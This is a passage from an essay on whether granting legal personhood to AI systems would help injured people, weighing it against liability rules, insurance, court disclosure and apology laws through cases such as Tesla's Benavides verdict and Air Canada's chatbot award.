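The main objection is that personhood would shield the people behind the machine. Lynn LoPucki argued in 2017 that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility and hide illegal activity. *Artificial Intelligence as a Moral Agent* describes Joanna Bryson's related worry that treating machines as agents shifts blame from their designers to the machines' supposed autonomy.

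Suppose the travel agent were a company with £50,000 in the bank, and a court awarded the crane worker £400,000. If the worker could claim only from the agent, he or she would lose £350,000 while the people who had profited from the agent kept their money. Brensing's holding company would prevent this by paying the rest. But that money would come from people whom an ordinary liability rule could have made pay anyway, so calling the agent a person would have added little.

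Personhood might add more where there is nobody left to sue. Brensing cites Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind on "orphan" AI, a system whose owner has disappeared. If such a system held money in its own name, a court could seize it. Compulsory insurance, like that required for cars, could do much the same without making the system a person, though someone would have to keep paying the premiums.

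Brensing thinks it is already hard to assign responsibility under existing law. When a self-driving car crashes because of its learning algorithm, he writes, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can be held fully accountable in traditional terms. The Benavides jury did apportion fault, but a driver was supposed to supervise Tesla's system. A car with no driver would be a better test of Brensing's claim, and even then a legislature could make the manufacturer liable.

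### What payment leaves undone

Legal liability gives an injured person someone to claim against, and it can make companies more careful. The Senate Judiciary Committee argued that the risk of being sued encourages people to act reasonably. How strongly it affects companies depends on the sums involved. Air Canada could pay many awards of $812 before it became cheaper to test every answer its chatbot might give, but an award of $243 million gives Tesla a good reason to reconsider how it describes and restricts Autopilot.

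A lawsuit can also produce an explanation, because a court can force a company to hand over its records. But most disputes settle before trial, and the public may then learn very little. Tesla turned down an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60 million. If it had accepted, the victims would have been paid sooner, but no jury would have heard the evidence about Autopilot.

Someone can owe compensation for a harm without deserving blame for it. Under strict liability, a careful manufacturer and a reckless one may owe the same amount for the same injury. This helps a victim who needs money, but not one who wants to know whether somebody did wrong.

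A court also cannot make anyone sorry. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt, not to apologise. Companies often avoid apologising in case a court treats it as an admission of fault. Legislators can help by passing a law like British Columbia's, under which an apology has not counted as such an admission since 2006. With similar protection, the finance director could apologise to the crane worker while the lawyers were still deciding who should pay.
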